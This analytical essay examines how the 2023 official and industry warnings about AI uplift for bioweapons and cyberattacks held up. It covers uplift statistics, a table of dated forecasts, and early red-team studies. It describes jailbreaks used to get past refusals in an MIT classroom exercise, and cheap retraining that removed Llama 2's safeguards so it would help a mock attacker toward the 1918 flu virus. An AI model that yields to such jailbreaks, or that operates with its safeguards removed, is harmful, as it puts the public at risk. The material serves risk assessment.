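# How the 2023 Official Warnings about AI, Biological Weapons and Cyberattacks Held Up

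## The warnings of 2023 and the idea of uplift

In 2023, governments, security agencies and the heads of AI companies publicly warned that artificial intelligence would soon make biological attacks and cyberattacks easier to carry out. They were thinking mainly of chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then train these programs further to answer questions and follow instructions. The people giving the warnings feared that such a program could give an untrained person help that had previously required an expert. Some gave timeframes. In July 2023, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic gave the US Senate a forecast for the next two to three years, a period that has now ended.

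Warnings like these depend on how much more people can do with an AI model than without one. Researchers call this difference uplift.

### What chatbots could do in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable chatbot model of its day, in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put its score on a simulated bar exam at around the top 10% of test takers, whereas its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. The results were uneven in biology and programming, the fields that matter for the warnings. GPT-4 reached at least the 99th percentile on a semifinal paper of the USA Biology Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, was below the 5th percentile, and it solved only 3 of 45 hard exercises on LeetCode, another programming site. It did better at writing short Python functions, passing 67% of the problems in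 a standard test.

GPT-4's test scores therefore made it look far stronger at biology than at difficult programming. But an olympiad exam mostly tests book knowledge, so a high score is poor evidence that anyone could use the model to get an experiment to work.

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) reported that the model scored 71.2% on the same Python test, up from 56.0% for the previous version, and that users could now paste in hundreds of pages of technical documentation at once. Anthropic conceded that no model was immune from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. OpenAI cautioned that GPT-4 was not fully reliable and could "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as facts.

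Developers had also begun to build agents, AI models that carry out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, reported that agents struggled with most tasks, often got stuck in loops and could not correct themselves. A chatbot in 2023 was mostly an adviser, and a person still had to ask the questions, judge the answers and do the work.

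### How the warnings unfolded

On 8 March 2023, before GPT-4 was public, Jason Matheny told the Senate's homeland security committee that the country was unprepared for dangers including new cyber weapons and the design of advanced biological weapons (Matheny, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). Matheny was president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. OpenAI published its own account of the risks with GPT-4 later that month. It had asked outside experts to probe the model before release, and three pages of the account dealt with the proliferation of weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, 2023). On 19 April, Matheny repeated his concern to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity (Matheny, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

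Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. Weapons were a minor theme of the hearing. Senators spent much of their time on elections, jobs, copyright and whether AI companies should need a licence, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to name capabilities that should make a model require a licence, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

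On 21 July, seven AI companies announced voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities. By the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July, the emphasis had changed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, centred his evidence on biology. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) described a substantial risk that within two to three years, without appropriate safeguards, AI would greatly widen the range of people able to mount a large-scale biological attack. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the witnesses' statements in advance. He opened by putting the timeline at two years and added that it might be shorter, according to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

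Governments said more in the autumn. On 26 October the UK published three papers to accompany a speech by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak: a discussion paper on AI's capabilities and risks, a report on security risks up to 2025 that drew partly on intelligence assessments, and a set of scenarios for 2030 from the Government Office for Science (UK government, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*). On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Two days later, the UK opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including rivals the United States and China, had agreed a joint declaration with the European Union. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records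 their special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, a worry that individual witnesses had raised in committee hearings less than eight months earlier.

### Whose warnings count

The heads of AI companies are not public officials, but there are good reasons to hold their warnings to the same standard as those from governments and security agencies. In 2023 they had information that governments lacked. Matheny told senators that most of the expertise needed to assess AI was in the private sector, and that national security bodies had rarely drawn on it. Amodei argued that work at the frontier allowed a company to "see ahead and warn about risks", and he reported that Anthropic had already briefed US officials on its biology research. He and Altman both testified under oath, at the invitation of a committee that was deciding how to legislate, so their warnings served the same purpose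 as official advice.

The objection to these warnings is that the speakers had something to sell. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record that the big companies were in effect asking for trust, and he questioned why anyone should give it with so much money at stake. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. A chief executive who calls a product potentially dangerous also advertises its power, and strict licensing can burden small rivals more than a rich incumbent. Altman did ask senators to spare smaller companies and open-source developers from the heaviest rules, which counts somewhat against the more cynical reading. A speaker's motive does little to show whether a forecast was right, but it is a reason to want outside evidence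 before believing the forecast.

Other statements from 2023 were less official. Matheny had directed research for the US intelligence agencies and served in the White House, but he testified as the head of a private organisation and said his opinions were his own. Academic witnesses such as Marcus also spoke for themselves. The UK government published its discussion paper to inform the summit, but noted that the text did not represent official policy.

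### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful or dual-use task with an AI model than with the other tools available, which usually means the internet alone. (Dual-use work is work that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.) An invented example shows how to put a number on it. Suppose 200 people attempt the same task. Half of them may use the internet, and 10 of those 100 succeed. The other half may use the internet and an AI model, and 15 of those 100 succeed. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it:

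15% ÷ 10% = 1.5

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. Here AI raised the success rate by half, or by five people in every hundred.

The result depends heavily on what the people without AI have to work with. The table below uses invented numbers and varies only the comparison group.

| What the comparison group may use | Successes without AI, per 100 | Successes with AI, per 100 | Risk ratio |
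|---|---|---|---|
| Their own memory only | 3 | 15 | 5.0 |
| The internet | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| The internet and a patient tutor | 14 | 15 | 1.07 |

Someone could alarm an audience by reporting the first row, or reassure it by reporting the last, without misstating a figure. For most warnings about misuse the middle row is the relevant one, because a would-be attacker in 2023 already had a search engine. A test in which experts only ask a model questions and grade its answers has no comparison group, so it produces no risk ratio. It can establish that the model gives correct information, but a quick search may turn up the same information. The UK government acknowledged this gap in an October 2023 discussion paper, which said it remained unclear whether AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for them.

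The ratio can mislead in other ways too. It is 1.5 whether success rises from 2 people in 100 to 3 or from 60 to 90, which are very different situations for anyone worried about attacks. If 90 in 100 already succeed without AI, the ratio cannot exceed 1.11, however good the model is. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio cannot be calculated.

Chance also affects the results, especially in small trials. If the 10 and 15 successes had come from a real experiment with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true ratios that would fit the data) would run from about 0.7 to 3.2. That range includes a lower success rate, no effect and a tripling of success. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 1.9. A trial that finds "no significant uplift" may therefore have been too small to detect a moderate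 uplift.

Uplift can also be measured by time saved, since AI may help an expert who would have succeeded anyway finish sooner. In its discussion of cyberattacks, the UK government distinguished between AI that advises less skilled attackers and AI that saves skilled ones time.

### From a model's knowledge to harm

A warning that AI will lead to attacks assumes a chain of five steps:

1. The model holds the relevant knowledge.
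2. A user can draw that knowledge out.
3. The user can act on it.
4. Someone who intends harm does so.
5. Harm follows.

Exam scores and expert question sessions are evidence about the first step. The second depends on safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests. These were weak in 2023. The UK government noted that simple jailbreaks often defeated them, and that anyone with a copy of an openly released model could remove its safety features fairly cheaply. An answer is also of limited use to someone who cannot tell whether it is correct or a hallucination, and novices are the least able to tell.

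Uplift trials try to determine whether a user can act on the answers. They recruit ordinary volunteers, so evidence about intent comes instead from police cases, intelligence and companies' records of misuse. The last step depends on factors outside the AI model, including whether the attacker makes a mistake, whether the authorities notice in time and how well the target can defend itself.

The chance of harm is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the ones before it have happened. If AI raises the share of users who can act on what they learn from 10% to 15% and nothing else changes, the chance of harm rises by half. But the chances of the later steps may well change too, depending on who the additional five people in every hundred are. If they are all conscientious students with no wish to hurt anyone, the risk hardly rises. If they include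 people who already wanted to carry out an attack and lacked only the skill, it could rise by much more than half. Amodei's forecast of how many people would have the technical capability for an attack covers the chain only as far as the third step. How many of them would want to use it is a separate question, on which an AI company has no special expertise.

### Why biology and cyberattacks differ

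An attack on a computer system happens entirely in software. The text a model produces, such as a working program or a convincing fraudulent email, can be part of the attack. An attacker who fails can often try again within minutes, at almost no cost, and the error message may show what went wrong. If the model runs as an agent, it can carry out some of the steps itself, so the user needs less skill to act on its advice.

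To carry out a biological attack, someone must obtain materials and equipment, then work with living material in what researchers call a wet lab. Much of that work relies on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Experiments take days or weeks and can fail for reasons that no instructions mention. A chatbot can explain a method and suggest why an attempt went wrong, but it cannot provide hands-on practice. The UK government concluded in October 2023 that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work, but that near-future advances in AI and laboratory automation could lower some of them. Language models connected to laboratory robots, or to remote "cloud labs" that run experiments to order, could already instruct that equipment directly.

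The available evidence also differs between cyberattacks and biological attacks. Cyberattacks happen every day, so investigators can look for AI use in a large and growing number of real cases. The UK government's 2023 paper already cited criminals who used AI in scams and hackers who claimed that ChatGPT helped them rewrite malicious software. Biological attacks are very rare. A few years without one would be likely whether or not AI had raised the risk, so their absence is weak evidence of safety. Assessing the biological risk therefore depends mostly on experiments that measure how far ordinary people get with a model's help.

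## The claims on record and what would test them

A forecast can be tested only if the forecaster says what will happen and by when. Many forecasts also depend on a condition, such as whether companies add safeguards, and a careful forecaster attaches a probability. The 2023 warnings varied widely on these points. Some came with a deadline of one, two or three years. Others were only claims that AI "could" do something dangerous, which no later event can disprove. Officials also made reassuring predictions, which need the same checks.

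### Amodei's forecast about biology

Dario Amodei gave the most detailed dated warning about biology on 25 July 2023. He testified that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months studying whether AI could supply that knowledge, and he said the models of the day could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would supply all the "missing pieces" without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations". Far more people might then have the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack.

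Two to three years after the hearing means July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei made a claim about what models would be able to do in that period without safeguards. He did not predict an attack, so the absence of a biological attack by July 2026 would not count against his claim, and an attack by someone who never used AI would not support it.

Because of the condition about guardrails, a fair test has to examine a model before its developer adds safeguards, or after someone has removed them. Anthropic had already trained its public model to be less likely to answer harmful biology questions, and it had built systems to identify and disrupt users who broke its rules. If a protected model refuses to help, testers learn only that the safeguard worked on that occasion, not what the model could have done without it. Amodei doubted that guardrails would cover every model. He warned that bad actors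 could build their own AI, steal it from a company, or adapt an open-source model if a powerful enough one became available. Openly released models are the closest to the unprotected case he described, and anyone can test them.

Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's exact comparison, because Amodei described the research only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He did not list the difficult steps in his testimony, presumably because such a list would help an attacker. Other researchers have to choose their own stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory problems or harmless experiments that need similar skills. It is also unclear whether the "missing pieces" include hands-on skill. Most of the passage concerns knowledge, which a written test can measure, but someone who has all the knowledge and keeps ruining the experiment does not have the technical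 capability for an attack. If the claim covers hands-on skill, only a trial in a wet lab could test it.

Amodei attached no number to the phrase "substantial risk". Suppose he meant 30%, and a sceptic at the time would have said 5%. If models do fill in all the missing steps, that outcome was six times as likely on Amodei's view as on the sceptic's (30 ÷ 5), which is good evidence that he understood the situation better. If they do not, the result favours the sceptic, but only by 95 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1. With a single forecast, someone who warns of a risk well below 50% gains a lot of credit if the event happens and loses little if it doesn't. Such a warning is not dishonest, since people should hear about serious risks that will probably not materialise.

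### How the two-year warnings changed in the retelling

In his shorter oral statement at the same hearing, as transcribed by Hendrix, Amodei repeated the "substantial risk" but left out the condition about guardrails. He spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks", then mentioned that Anthropic had put mitigations in its own models. Researchers need a model without safeguards to test the written version, but the spoken version, taken by itself, needs to be tested on the models people would actually use.

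Press coverage simplified the claim further. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* described Amodei as fearing that people could use AI to create dangerous viruses and other bioweapons "in as little as two years". This keeps the earliest date but omits the third year of his estimate and his qualification about safeguards. The written testimony is the fairest version to judge him by, because he prepared it in advance and it contains his qualifications.

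Something similar had happened seven weeks earlier to Matt Clifford, who was advising Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on the UK's AI taskforce. In a television interview on 5 June, he spoke of biological or cyber threats that "could kill many humans", though not all of them, from the models he expected in two years' time, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). The IET, a professional body for engineers, reported that Clifford later said the headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views. His words support a narrower claim, that the models of June 2025 would be capable enough to make such threats possible.

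Clifford also made a claim about the present, which anyone with the right expertise could have checked immediately. He told the interviewer that people could already use AI to get "new recipes for bio weapons" or to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. This went further than Amodei, who found that summer's models incomplete and unreliable. Both statements can be true only if Clifford was counting recipes that don't work, which would make his claim a weak one.

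### The UK forecasts and the probability yardstick

The UK government made a whole series of checkable forecasts in one of the three papers it published on 26 October 2023. The UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* deals with generative AI, meaning systems that create new content such as text and images. It leaves out military uses. The analysts who wrote it took many of their expressions of probability from a fixed scale, the probability yardstick, which ties each phrase to a range of percentages. Without such a scale, one reader may take "unlikely" to mean one chance in ten and another may take it to mean four in ten. The web version of the paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, gives the ranges:

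| Phrase | Probability | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI fully automates computer hacking |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI speeds up the development of some other technologies, such as biotechnology |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Political activists and lone actors use generative AI for their own purposes |
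| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals take up generative AI as fast as the general population |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Generative AI enables less skilled attackers to do what they could not do before |

The ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who gives something a 22% chance has to move it up or down.

The analysts called the full automation of hacking "unlikely", which on this scale means a chance of between one in four and about one in three. If it had happened, the forecast would not have been clearly wrong. They took a bigger risk with their reputation when they wrote "almost certainly", because forecasts at that level should fail no more than one time in twenty.

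Several important sentences do not use the probability scale. The UK government wrote that generative AI "can be used to" make cyber intrusions faster, more effective and larger in scale, either through tailored phishing (fraudulent messages aimed at a particular victim) or by replicating malware (malicious software). This only describes a possibility. The summary made a stronger claim, that AI "will increase sharply the speed and scale of some threats", without giving a probability or listing the threats. The government also wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using AI to create novel malware, but did not state the comparison. It probably meant the other crimes in the same paragraph, including scams, ransomware and voice cloning, which AI would "highly likely" make more frequent and more sophisticated.

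The forecasts also vary in how much evidence it would take to prove them wrong. The forecast that less skilled attackers would almost certainly increase could easily come true. The word "attacks" covers fraud and impersonation as well as hacking, so a few well-documented cases would be enough to confirm it. The hard part is showing that the attacker could not have managed without AI.

The most reassuring forecast about physical weapons is even harder to prove wrong. It was that dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly remain "an impediment" to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. Any obstacle, however small, would make that true. In the same paper, the analysts observed that barriers such as obtaining components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge had been falling, and that AI could accelerate the trend. The forecast does not cover whether the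 obstacles would be as high in 2025 as they were in 2023, which a worried reader would want to know.

The forecast about open-source models is the easiest to check, because researchers can run the same tests on open and commercial models and compare the scores. The forecast matters for security because the safeguards on open models are easy to remove. If open models lag behind, developers of the strongest systems keep some control over who can use those systems and for what.

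Finally, the analysts ranked digital risks, including cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, as the most likely to materialise and the highest in impact over the period to 2025. This ranking could be right even if AI caused little harm overall. It is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, where the analysts expected risks to political systems and societies to become as significant as digital risks over the same period. If both kinds turned out equally serious, it would be unclear which statement the analysts would stand by.

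The paper also warned that if people misunderstood generative AI, the resulting public anxiety could keep them from adopting it and from gaining some of its benefits.

### When "by 2025" ends

The UK paper's forecasts have no single end date. Most run "to 2025" or "by 2025", which could mean the start of the year, a little over 14 months after publication, or the end of it, 26 months after. The overview of risks uses "over the next 18 months", which ends in late April 2025.

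The forecast period could be read as ending in spring 2025 or at the end of that year. The analysts expected some increases in risk to come "beyond 2025", which suggests that the period they covered included 2025. But the 18 months are the only limit they gave as a length of time, so spring 2025 is the best choice if there has to be one date. An event in October 2025 would then come too late, although many ordinary readers of a paper about risks "to 2025" would count it. It is fairest to judge each forecast as of spring 2025 and again as of the end of the year, and to report both results if they differ.

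A later deadline favours predictions that something will happen over predictions that it won't. The analysts expected that AI would not automate hacking, and setting the deadline at the end of the year adds eight months in which they could be proved wrong.

The web version does not clear this up. The UK government updated it on 28 April 2025, just after the 18 months had run out, but its judgements and their wording match the 2023 PDF. The forecasts are therefore still those of October 2023, made without hindsight. The web page adds written descriptions of the charts, including the yardstick, and prints the passage on cyberattacks twice, apparently by mistake.

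### Forecasts from US security agencies

On 11 April 2023, Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the CSIS transcript, *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA's Rob Joyce* (2023), he asked whether ChatGPT would automate all attacks on organisations in the next year. He also asked whether someone could give it a piece of software and have it find all the zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. He answered no. He said AI would not replace hackers in the near term, but hackers who used it would become much more effective and would outperform those who did not.

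Later that month, Joyce again played down the idea of a "magical technical capability" that would exploit everything, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. But he told his audience to "buckle up", because he thought that a year later there would be "a bunch of examples" of AI in attackers' hands. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the rest of the sentence, which refers to cases where AI had been weaponised and "where it's succeeded". In IAPP's account he was a little less sure, saying only that such cases would not surprise him. Both accounts put the deadline in late April 2024. A handful of confirmed cases would prove Joyce right, but because he said "succeeded", evidence that hackers had asked a chatbot for help would not be enough.

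On 14 September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024*, its annual assessment of threats for the year ahead (Benjamin, 2023; DHS, 2023). DHS judged that accessible AI tools "likely will bolster our adversaries' tactics". In the summary, it said attackers were already using AI to develop tools that let them compromise more victims, with larger, faster and more evasive attacks. In a more detailed passage, quoted by the trade publication Industrial Cyber, DHS reported only that malicious actors "have begun testing the capabilities of AI-developed malware". That is a much weaker claim than saying AI helps them compromise more victims, and it fits better with what the UK analysts wrote about novel malware six weeks later.

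DHS was fairly reassuring about weapons, judging that the deliberate use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats against the United States "will likely be limited". It also said that the growing link between AI and scientific research, especially in biotechnology, raised the potential for people to create new chemical compounds that endanger public health, whether deliberately or by accident. A successful attack with many victims would be strong evidence against the forecast, but a year without one would do little to confirm it. The UK yardstick's percentages do not apply to DHS's "likely".

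### Warnings without a deadline

Other prominent statements of 2023 about what AI could do gave no timeframe. Such a claim can be proved right if the event happens, but it can't be proved wrong, because the event might still happen later.

Jason Matheny's testimony in March warned of new cyber and biological weapons without giving a timeframe or a probability. Matheny also recommended more spending on biosecurity because AI might help people design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". In July, Amodei described a different danger, that more people would gain abilities that only experts had. Presumably only skilled people could make the pathogens Matheny described, so a trial with untrained volunteers can test Amodei's fear but not Matheny's.

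Sam Altman made no forecast about weapons at his May hearing either. He called help with novel biological agents "a great threshold" for licensing but did not estimate when a model would cross it (the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*). When reporters asked him afterwards for examples of "scary AI", he named AI that could design novel pathogens and AI that could hack into computer systems (Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*).

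Altman was more definite when he reassured senators. He told them that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks", according to the transcript by Hendrix. He also claimed that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability. Researchers could have checked this second claim in 2023 by sending the same requests to GPT-4 and its rivals and counting the refusals. The first claim is much harder to test because it requires weighing all of the tools' benefits against all of their risks.

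Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, testified alongside Amodei in July. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) described the use of AI as an intentionally harmful tool as "already a possibility with present systems". Bengio also judged that current and upcoming systems were "likely to lower the barrier to entry" for dual-use research. He set no date for misuse, though he thought a separate danger, people losing control of an AI system, could emerge in as little as a few years. His claim about the barrier to entry can still be tested, because it implies a risk ratio above 1 in a well-run uplift trial. But if a trial finds no effect, a defender of the claim can always argue that the next model will have one.

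In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He also called his government's new papers a "stark warning" and cautioned that getting AI wrong could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build (LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023)). He told listeners not to lose sleep at that point over the most extreme risk, a loss of human control over AI. Sunak emphasised weapons, while his own analysts put digital risks first and expected supply chains to keep hindering sophisticated physical attacks. These positions don't contradict each other, and Sunak's claim can't be proved right or wrong, because "could make it easier" is compatible with almost any outcome. The Bletchley Declaration, a week later, expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, which is no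 easier to test.

Another of the papers that Sunak was presenting, the UK Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, set out scenarios for 2030, which is still four years away. The office found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but noted that many experts thought one highly unlikely. It also gave readers a reason to be careful with forecasts from companies. Discussing claims that AI would soon match humans at most tasks, it judged that the need to attract investment and users was "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private.

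### What would count for or against each claim

The table below covers the claims that had a deadline. Only Amodei's claim had an explicit condition. For the UK forecasts, "2025" means spring 2025 on the stricter reading and the end of 2025 on the looser one.

| Who and when (2023) | Claim | Deadline and condition | Stated probability | What would show it right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyce of the NSA, 11 April, in CSIS | AI will "certainly not in the near term" replace hackers | April 2024 for automating all attacks | A flat no | Wrong if AI could by then attack organisations without human hackers |
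| Joyce, late April, in Cybersecurity Dive | There will be "a bunch of examples" of AI in attacks | April 2024 | "I think" | Right if investigators documented several attacks that succeeded with AI's help |
| Clifford, 5 June, in The Irish Times | Threats that "could kill many humans" from the models of two years later | June 2025 | None | Right if models of mid-2025 gave real help towards an attack with mass casualties; hard to prove wrong |
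| Amodei, 25 July | AI "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces" for biological attacks | July 2025 to July 2026, without appropriate guardrails | "Substantial risk" | Right if a model without safeguards supplied every step that the internet and textbooks lack |
| DHS, 14 September | AI "likely will bolster our adversaries' tactics" | About September 2024 | "Likely" | Right if AI made real attacks larger, faster or harder to detect |
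| DHS, 14 September | Deliberate chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on the US "will likely be limited" | About September 2024 | "Likely" | Wrong if a deliberate attack caused many casualties |
| UK government, 26 October | Less skilled attackers will manage "previously unattainable attacks" | 2025 | 95–100% | Right if people carried out attacks with AI that were clearly beyond their own skill |
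| UK government, 26 October | AI can bring "faster paced, more effective and larger scale cyber intrusion" | 2025 | None | Right if attackers with AI broke in faster, more often or more widely than similar attackers without it |
| UK government, 26 October | Criminals are "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware with AI | 2025 | Not on the scale | Wrong if AI-made novel malware became as common as AI-assisted scams |
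| UK government, 26 October | AI is "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking" | 2025 | 25–35% that it would | The event occurs if AI carries out whole attacks on real targets without human help |
| UK government, 26 October | Physical supply chains will "remain an impediment" to sophisticated physical attacks | 2025 | 95–100% | Wrong only if getting materials and equipment no longer hindered attackers |
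| UK government, 26 October | Open-source models are "highly unlikely to be more capable" than the leading commercial ones | 2025 | 10–20% that they would be | The event occurs if an open model beats the best commercial ones across a broad set of tests |
| UK government, 26 October | Digital risks are the "most likely to manifest" and will have the highest impact | 2025 | None; a ranking | Wrong if AI caused more harm through physical attacks or political manipulation |

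Some of these tests depend on a choice of definition. Joyce spoke of automating "all" attacks, and the UK analysts of hacking that AI would "fully" automate. Read strictly, this would leave human hackers with nothing to do, which was never likely within a year or two. The table uses a looser reading, in which an AI agent completes whole attacks on real targets, from finding a way in to stealing the data, with no human help. It was much harder to predict in 2023 whether that would happen, so it is more useful to check. People could still disagree about which attacks count, because breaking into a practice network with known weaknesses is much easier than breaking into a well-defended company, and an agent that needs a person to approve two decisions has done nearly the same thing as one that needs no help.

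The term "novel malware" is also ambiguous. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Joyce expected AI to help attackers rewrite existing code so that it looked unfamiliar to defenders. A rewritten copy can get past security software that relies on recognising old code, but it does nothing the original could not. If such copies count as novel, criminals needed only modest help from AI to prove the UK analysts wrong. A more natural definition covers only malware that works in a new way.

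Most of the claims about cyberattacks can only be tested against real incidents, and investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. A fraudulent email from a chatbot can look just like one from a fluent human writer. Matheny pointed out in March 2023 that AI lacks the usual intelligence signatures that separate malicious from benign use or allow analysts to identify a culprit with certainty. A company that runs a chatbot can look for suspicious requests in its own records, but nobody has such records for an open model that a criminal runs on a private computer. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and a small number is weak evidence that attackers are not using AI. Researchers who test the biology claims have an advantage because, in an experiment, they decide who may use the model and can watch how far each person gets.

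## What the biology warnings rested on and the first controlled tests

Dario Amodei warned senators in July 2023, but the first published tests comparing people using a chatbot with people using only the internet did not come out until January 2024. Before then, the warnings about biology rested mainly on a private study by Amodei's company, a classroom exercise and an extrapolation from the pace of AI progress.

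### Anthropic's study and the extrapolation

Anthropic outlined its research the day after the hearing in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The company said it had spent more than 150 hours over six months working with leading biosecurity experts, who tried to draw harmful biological information out of its model. This kind of testing, in which people play the attacker, is called red-teaming. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public product, and they learned to jailbreak the model. Anthropic and the experts first worked out what an attacker would need to know, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. A single alarming answer is weak evidence of a threat, because an attacker usually has to combine many correct pieces of information.

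The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, infrequently in most areas but more often in some. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker who already had the internet to work faster and to do some things they otherwise could not. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

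Anthropic had not measured either effect. In the same article, it listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. It also withheld its quantitative results as too sensitive, so outsiders do not know how many questions the experts asked or how often the model answered correctly. Amodei told senators that all the officials and private researchers he had briefed found the results "disquieting". They had seen more than the public had, but no comparison group.

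The forecast for 2025 and 2026 needed a further step. Amodei estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He put the growth in the number of chips at two to five times a year. Chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. At the slowest of these rates, the product grows 32-fold in two years:

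4 (number) × 2 (speed) × 4 (algorithms) = 32

At the fastest rates it grows 20-fold each year, or 8,000-fold in three years. This range is very wide, and it describes only what goes into a model. To predict what models could do in biology, Amodei had to assume that more training would make them better at each difficult step. The published support for that assumption was Anthropic's observation that larger models did better.

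### Two exercises at MIT

The public evidence was thinner. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in June 2023, seven weeks before the hearing, described a one-hour exercise in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without a scientific background split into three groups of three or four and asked GPT-4 and several other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Within the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that scientists already considered potential threats and had pointed the groups to published laboratory methods. Two groups used well-known jailbreaks to get past occasional refusals. The third told the chatbots it was worried about laboratory accidents and met no refusals.

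Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified". The exercise can't support such a strong claim. No group attempted the task with a search engine alone, and all the participants could search the web on their own devices. The paper relied on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had found methods they lacked the skill to carry out, and the chatbots had left out an essential requirement for one of the viruses. The researchers themselves called their work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert to a pandemic, though they attributed this more to gaps in public knowledge about suitable viruses than to the chatbots' weaknesses.

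Kevin Esvelt, the MIT researcher who conceived that exercise, also worked on a second study, published in October after most of the year's warnings. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when someone removes a model's safeguards. Meta had published Llama 2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could run or alter the model. The researchers compared the original with a version that outside developers had retrained to answer any request.

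Seventeen volunteers took part, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They played terrorists who wanted to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic and were open about their intentions. The team chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to related strains, which makes a new pandemic from it unlikely. The volunteers spent one to three hours questioning both versions of the model and could look things up online.

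The original model almost always refused openly malicious requests, and the altered one almost always tried to help. Even so, none of the volunteers obtained all the information on the researchers' private checklist for any route to the virus, though one came very close. They lost a lot of time to invented references and false statements. The researchers then questioned the altered model themselves and obtained everything they needed for one route in less than an hour. The model could supply the information, but in 2023 it still took an expert to recognise which of its answers were wrong.

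The study also supports Amodei's worry that one company's guardrails would not protect against every model. Gopal and colleagues estimated that training Llama 2 cost several million dollars, while the retraining that removed its safeguards cost about $200. But because they compared a model with safeguards to one without, they measured the effect of safeguards, not uplift. They anticipated the objection that their volunteers could have found the information elsewhere, and replied that people use chatbots for things they could look up because it is quicker and easier, and that ease affects what people attempt. That is plausible, but only a comparison with internet users could show how much difference that ease makes. The researchers thought that the models of 2023 had "arguably" not yet become too dangerous to release openly, but they expected future models to be.

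### RAND's comparison with the internet

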